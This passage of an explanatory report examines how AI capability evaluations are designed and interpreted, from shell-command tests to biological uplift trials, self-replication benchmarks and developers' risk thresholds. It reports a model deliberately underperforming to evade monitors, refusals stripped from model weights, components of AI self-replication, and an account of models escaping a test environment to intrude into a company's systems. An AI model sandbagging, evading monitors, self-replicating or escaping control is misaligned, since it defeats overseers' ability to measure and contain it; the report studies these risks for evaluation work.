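AI judges are also less reliable at finding false failures than their high recall suggests, because they flag sound tasks too. Against the manual check, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged nine. An independent team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark by hand, and the two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. The AI judges produced a useful list for people to review, but accepting their verdicts without that review would have excused many real failures.

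### Failures on the shell test

Kirgis and colleagues avoid some of these excuses by fixing the order of the questions in their judges' rubric. The judge first asks whether the agent broke a written rule, then whether it ignored the user's request, and only then whether the answer key or the environment is at fault. For `/opt/mark`, the program that reports a hash to the evaluator's collector, a judge reading the run in a similar way has to distinguish a missing shell from at least four other causes of failure.

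| Cause of the failure | What the trace and logs contain | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A reply that declines, and no shell call | The assistant runs a familiar command, such as one that counts the words in a file |
| Blocked command | A shell call and an error from the harness, but no new process | The reference script sends the same call and gets the same error |
| Time-out | A shell call, and a program that starts late or doesn't finish within the limit | A rerun with a longer limit succeeds |
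| Different valid method | A successful shell call, but not the process record that the grader expects | The log contains another program that the shell tool started |
| No shell | No shell tool in the instructions, or an error that the tool doesn't exist | The reference script can't start any program |

A model may refuse without saying so. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose work Kirgis and colleagues cite, found that models in a cybersecurity test sometimes stopped engaging with the task, leaving neither a refusal nor an error in the trace. In the shell test, `/opt/mark` may look suspicious because it is an unfamiliar program that contacts a server, so the evaluator can explain in the instruction what it does and try again.

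When a model refuses a task, some products hand the task to another model. Artificial Analysis scores these runs like any others. That is reasonable for ranking complete products, but a claim about the original model needs to be backed by a trace that records which model made each call. Without that trace, an evaluator could miss the refusal and credit the original model with the other model's pass.

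When a run times out, the evaluator needs to know what used up the two minutes. If the program started after 110 seconds because the provider's service was busy, a longer limit will fix the problem. If the assistant spent the time asking for confirmation, the evaluator needs to add to the instruction that no confirmation is necessary. A correct hash that arrives after three minutes still shows that the program ran, although the run failed the test as written.

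Runs that use a different valid method are the hardest to judge fairly. Suppose the assistant uses its shell to run `at`, a command that schedules other programs, and the scheduler then starts `/opt/mark`. This run fails the specification because the parent processes of `/opt/mark` lead back to the scheduler and not to the shell tool. But the process log should also contain `at`, started by the shell tool. The assistant has therefore shown that it can start a program through its shell, although the evaluator was watching for `/opt/mark` and not `at`.

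The evaluator should record this run as a failure under the published rule, add a note about `at`, and repeat the test with an instruction to run the program directly. Changing the verdict without disclosing it would mean choosing the evidence after seeing the result. The same applies to the other causes in the table, and runs affected by them are often best reported as "inconclusive", with a count for each cause. Artificial Analysis treats refusals similarly. It scores a blocked run as zero but also publishes the share of blocked runs, which is the most that refusals could have lowered the score.

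### Wording the result

A report should use the past tense for what happened in a run and reserve "can" for what the evaluator has reason to expect in other runs. After a failed run, for example, the evaluator can write "The assistant did not start the program within two minutes," but should conclude "The assistant cannot run commands" only after ruling out every other cause. The four sentences below describe successful runs, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

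| Sentence in the report | Evidence that licenses it |
|---|---|
| "The assistant produced the correct time." | The reply, and a clock reading from the same moment |
| "The assistant requested `date` through its shell tool, and its answer matched the output that the harness returned." | A complete trace with the call, its output and the final answer |
| "The assistant started `/opt/mark` in the test container through its shell tool." | The correct hash at the collector, a process record that leads back to the shell tool, and control runs that failed with the shell off |
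| "The assistant ran an arbitrary command on the target machine." | All of the evidence for the previous sentence, but from the target machine itself, and for a command that the evaluator picked at random from a wide range after the harness was fixed |

The sentence about `date` uses "requested" because the trace alone doesn't prove that a process started. OpenAI's placeholder code returns an output without running anything, and another placeholder could return a plausible but made-up time. An evaluator who also has the process log can write "ran".

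In the last sentence, "arbitrary" means that the developer couldn't have prepared for this particular command, and choosing the command at random supports that quite well. But many readers will think it means that the assistant can run any command. Supporting that claim also requires reading the harness's permission rules, and a report that makes it should name the user account, the network access and any list of permitted commands.

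## When the intended capability cannot be tested directly: dangerous-capability evaluations

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a language model would enable a novice to make a dangerous virus, because a successful test would produce the virus. They therefore cannot resolve their doubts as they would with a shell test, by writing a better program and running the test again. Even a safe imitation of the work can take months and require many volunteers in a laboratory. Evaluators often test a neighbouring ability instead, such as whether the model can explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Such a *proxy test* is a deliberate case of capability adjacency, but people reading the score can easily forget that it measures only the neighbouring ability.

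### Ruling out and ruling in

Suppose a novice can't make the virus without expert help in working out why experiments fail. Let W be the whole capability, enabling a novice to make the virus, and let K be the component, giving that help. Then W → K. If every model with K also passes the proxy test (K → P), a failure counts against the whole capability:

not-P → not-K → not-W.

A pass doesn't support the reverse conclusion, because the model may have passed without K, and K is only part of what the novice needs. Even with good advice about a failed experiment, the novice still needs cells, equipment and manual skill.

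A model that can't do a simplified version of a dangerous task very probably can't do the real one, but success becomes weaker evidence of danger as the proxy gets easier. A dangerous model can also fail a very hard proxy. World-Class Biology, for example, tests niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test. A model that scored zero might still help someone follow a published procedure that doesn't require that knowledge.

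### Every route, for every user

Not-K implies not-W only if nobody can cause the harm without K. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, points out that several different combinations of capabilities can usually make a threat possible. A system is a risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination, so failing to meet a requirement rules out the danger only if every combination includes that requirement.

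Suppose an AI agent can enter a company's network either by tricking an employee with a tailored email or by exploiting a flaw in a server. Either way, it then has to move from the first machine to others. An agent that writes unconvincing emails may still get in through the server, but one that can't move between machines fails on both routes. This conclusion covers only the routes someone has thought of, and there may be others.

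A model's danger depends partly on what its user can already do, so a claim about that danger has to specify the user as well as the harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares users' existing abilities to the rungs of a ladder that a novice, an expert and a state have each partly built. A model that gives poor advice on failed experiments may be of little use to a novice, but a virologist can do that part alone and may want help with something else.

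### Helping the system to show what it can do

The step from K to P also fails if the evaluators haven't drawn out the model's full ability. In SecureBio's tests, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI intended to release refused to design genetic sequences that evade screening by DNA suppliers, but a version without learned refusals set a new high score on the same task. The refusal was a safeguard, but it wasn't evidence that the model lacked the ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals, so the safeguard may not last if a model's weights are public.

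A refusal can also contain a partial answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model refused in every run of one protein-design task, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the original task's criteria. Scoring every refusal as zero would have understated what the model could do.

Ordinary faults in the set-up lower scores too. The UK AI Security Institute raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving its harness. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's open-weight model Beam with twelve others, describes a smaller fault. The instructions gave the answer format as a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, which caused the grader to treat clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading to correct this.

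A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, and the UK institute had not detected any model doing so in its own test runs when it published its report. But a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model could have hidden it.

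### Written tests of virology

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical knowledge of virology, particularly troubleshooting experiments. According to SecureBio, the test has 322 questions, some with images, about methods with both legitimate and harmful uses. It leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it measures even dangerous knowledge only indirectly.

A model has to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. In the version Reflection AI used, each list has four to ten statements. A model that accepted or rejected each statement at random would get a four-statement list right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement list right 1 time in 1,024, so luck explains very little of a high score.

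GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June without OpenAI's Codex harness, according to SecureBio. Reflection used a newer version of the test and left out the questions with images. On the remaining 107 text questions, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Beam 52% and human experts 21.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions differ.

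Such scores are good evidence that a model can often give the right advice when an expert has written the question. The test covers none of the things a novice in a laboratory has to do: notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, recognise any bad advice, and then carry out the good advice by hand.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this gap directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

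The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The virus was an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein, used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
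| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards | not observed | not observed | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The internet-only group was the control. Five of its members completed the sequence, so a novice's success with a language model doesn't by itself show that the model helped. Showing that requires comparing the two groups, and the internet-only group did slightly better on the core sequence.

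Nine completions are too few to support a conclusion that the models had no effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above what they observed. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. For the 1.42 estimate, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the main analysis. Its interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the success rate, and the model puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. (The two upper limits of 2.62 are a coincidence.)

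Other results also suggested a modest benefit. When the tasks were divided into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also finished cell culture about six days sooner. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often proposed the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling a dish of cells is easier to show on video than to describe in text.

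The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success on a typical task of this kind by much more than 2.6. It also shows that a high score on a written test doesn't guarantee a large effect in the laboratory. It can't settle what 2026 models would do, because most participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

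The trial was itself a proxy, easier than a real attempt to cause harm in some ways and harder in others. It didn't require participants to equip a laboratory, obtain restricted materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a group intent on harm would have to. But such a group could spend years on the work, include a trained biologist, or use specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

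### Larger effects on paper

Studies limited to written or computer work find larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The groups did not clearly differ on a long-form virology test.

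The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with language models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also checked selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory, which is evidence that the instructions can work but not that a novice could carry them out. CSIS wrote that the 4.7 figure "substantiated protocol writing, not production." These studies used different people, tasks and models from the laboratory trial, so comparing their numbers gives only a rough idea of how much of the benefit is lost between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

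The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for a group without a model. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, since persistent people may ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success in cell culture.

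Developers have run smaller trials that stop at a written plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the other, the control group, had only basic internet resources. Removing the safeguards keeps refusals from hiding what the model can do, but the trial doesn't test whether participants could carry out their plans.

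Reflection AI ran a weaker version with Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with the rival model Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, almost entirely because one person scored 56.

The trial can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers material help to novices. It had no group without a model, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helped. If a model strongly helped one novice in ten, a group of ten would include no such novice about 35% of the time. The Kimi user who scored 56 may have been one of these strongly helped novices. Beam also refuses high-risk biology requests much more often than most of its rivals. If the version in the trial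 did so too, its low score may partly reflect refusals, which a determined user of an open-weight model could remove.

### Self-replication in parts

Another capability that evaluators can't safely test in full is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there. RepliBench, the UK institute's benchmark for this, divides the process into four parts:

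- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network
- obtaining computing power, which may involve getting money and passing a cloud provider's identity checks
- copying the model onto the new computers and starting it
- persisting there, so that the copy continues to run

The benchmark has 20 evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute reports a trend for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and to persist.

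An average can hide a weak part. Suppose a model succeeds at the four parts 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60% if all four count equally. The chance of completing all four in one attempt can't exceed 20%, the rate for the weakest part. If the parts are independent, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 6.5%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a 60% average doesn't mean a 60% chance of self-replication. But over ten independent attempts, the model would have about a 49% chance of succeeding at least once, unless someone noticed a failed attempt and stopped the model.

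For similar reasons, the institute declined to infer that models would succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of actions that a system would have to complete in sequence without being detected. The UK government described the report's results as "controlled tests, not real-world use." The institute also had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate, which is a separate question from whether they can.

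A model that fails one part of a replication evaluation may still be able to replicate. A model with public weights doesn't need to steal them, so a poor score for obtaining weights doesn't indicate whether it could replicate. A human accomplice could also provide the computer. Persistence is harder to do without, since a copy that stops immediately is of little use, but someone else could restart it.

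Testing a capability's parts separately can also understate what models will do in the real world. CSIS recounts how OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained more privileges and moved between systems. The incident showed models carrying out a long series of actions outside a controlled test, though it was an intrusion and not self-replication. The institute's RepliBench scores are also more than a year old, and they were trending upward.

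### Acting on a pass

A developer doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *L* the loss that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and *c* their cost. On average, the safeguards are worth having if

*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

If the loss is 25 times the cost, the threshold is 4%. Suppose a passed proxy raises *p* from 2% to 5%, which is above the threshold. The developer should now add the safeguards, even though the model still has a 95% chance of lacking the capability.

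This reasoning is sound, but it can make the test irrelevant. If the possible loss is large enough, *p* will stay above the threshold even if the model fails the proxy test, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the score. A developer who wants the test to matter should say beforehand what result would change the decision. The loss prevented also depends on how well the safeguards work. On one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones.

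Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers acquisition-plan trials, virology tasks and several other proxies. From these, the company could not rule out that the model would give people the level of help with weapons that calls for those safeguards. The release decision was made under uncertainty and is not evidence that Opus 4 could enable someone to build a biological weapon. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach its high-risk classification for biology and was already increasing its safety testing in preparation.

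The wording of later documents separates decisions from claims, sometimes within one sentence. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model "as having CB-1 capabilities", which concern existing weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. Treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about safeguards, while finding that it falls short of CB-2 is a judgement about the model. A month earlier, Anthropic had called the help that Claude Sonnet 5 could give "limited" and stated its uncertainty.

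In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. As a precaution, it strengthened its safeguards and paused work that didn't comply with them. OpenAI went further in September, stating in the system card that Astra "meets our Critical threshold."

| Model and date | Developer's position | What it commits the developer to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards | The tests don't exclude the danger |
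| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities | The safeguards should assume the danger is real |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability | The tests don't exclude the danger |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI says it meets the Critical threshold | The model has the capability |

The September claim needs much stronger evidence than the August one. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Evaluators can get much closer to testing these abilities directly than they can in biology. They can run a copy of the real software on an isolated machine and check whether the attack works, but they have no equivalent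 copy of a person, a laboratory and a dangerous virus.

Claims that a model is not dangerous need as much scrutiny, because they depend on both conditions for ruling out a capability. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a new chemical or biological weapon. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which outsiders may find hard to repeat.

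Reflection AI makes a narrower claim about Beam, rating its biological risk as "Limited", which under the company's framework means no material increase over comparable open-weight models. Beam could meet that standard and still be dangerous if the comparable models are dangerous too. If several developers each released a model slightly more capable than the last, each could correctly report no material increase even as the total increase became large. Preventing this requires a fixed reference point, such as what the same people can do with the internet alone.
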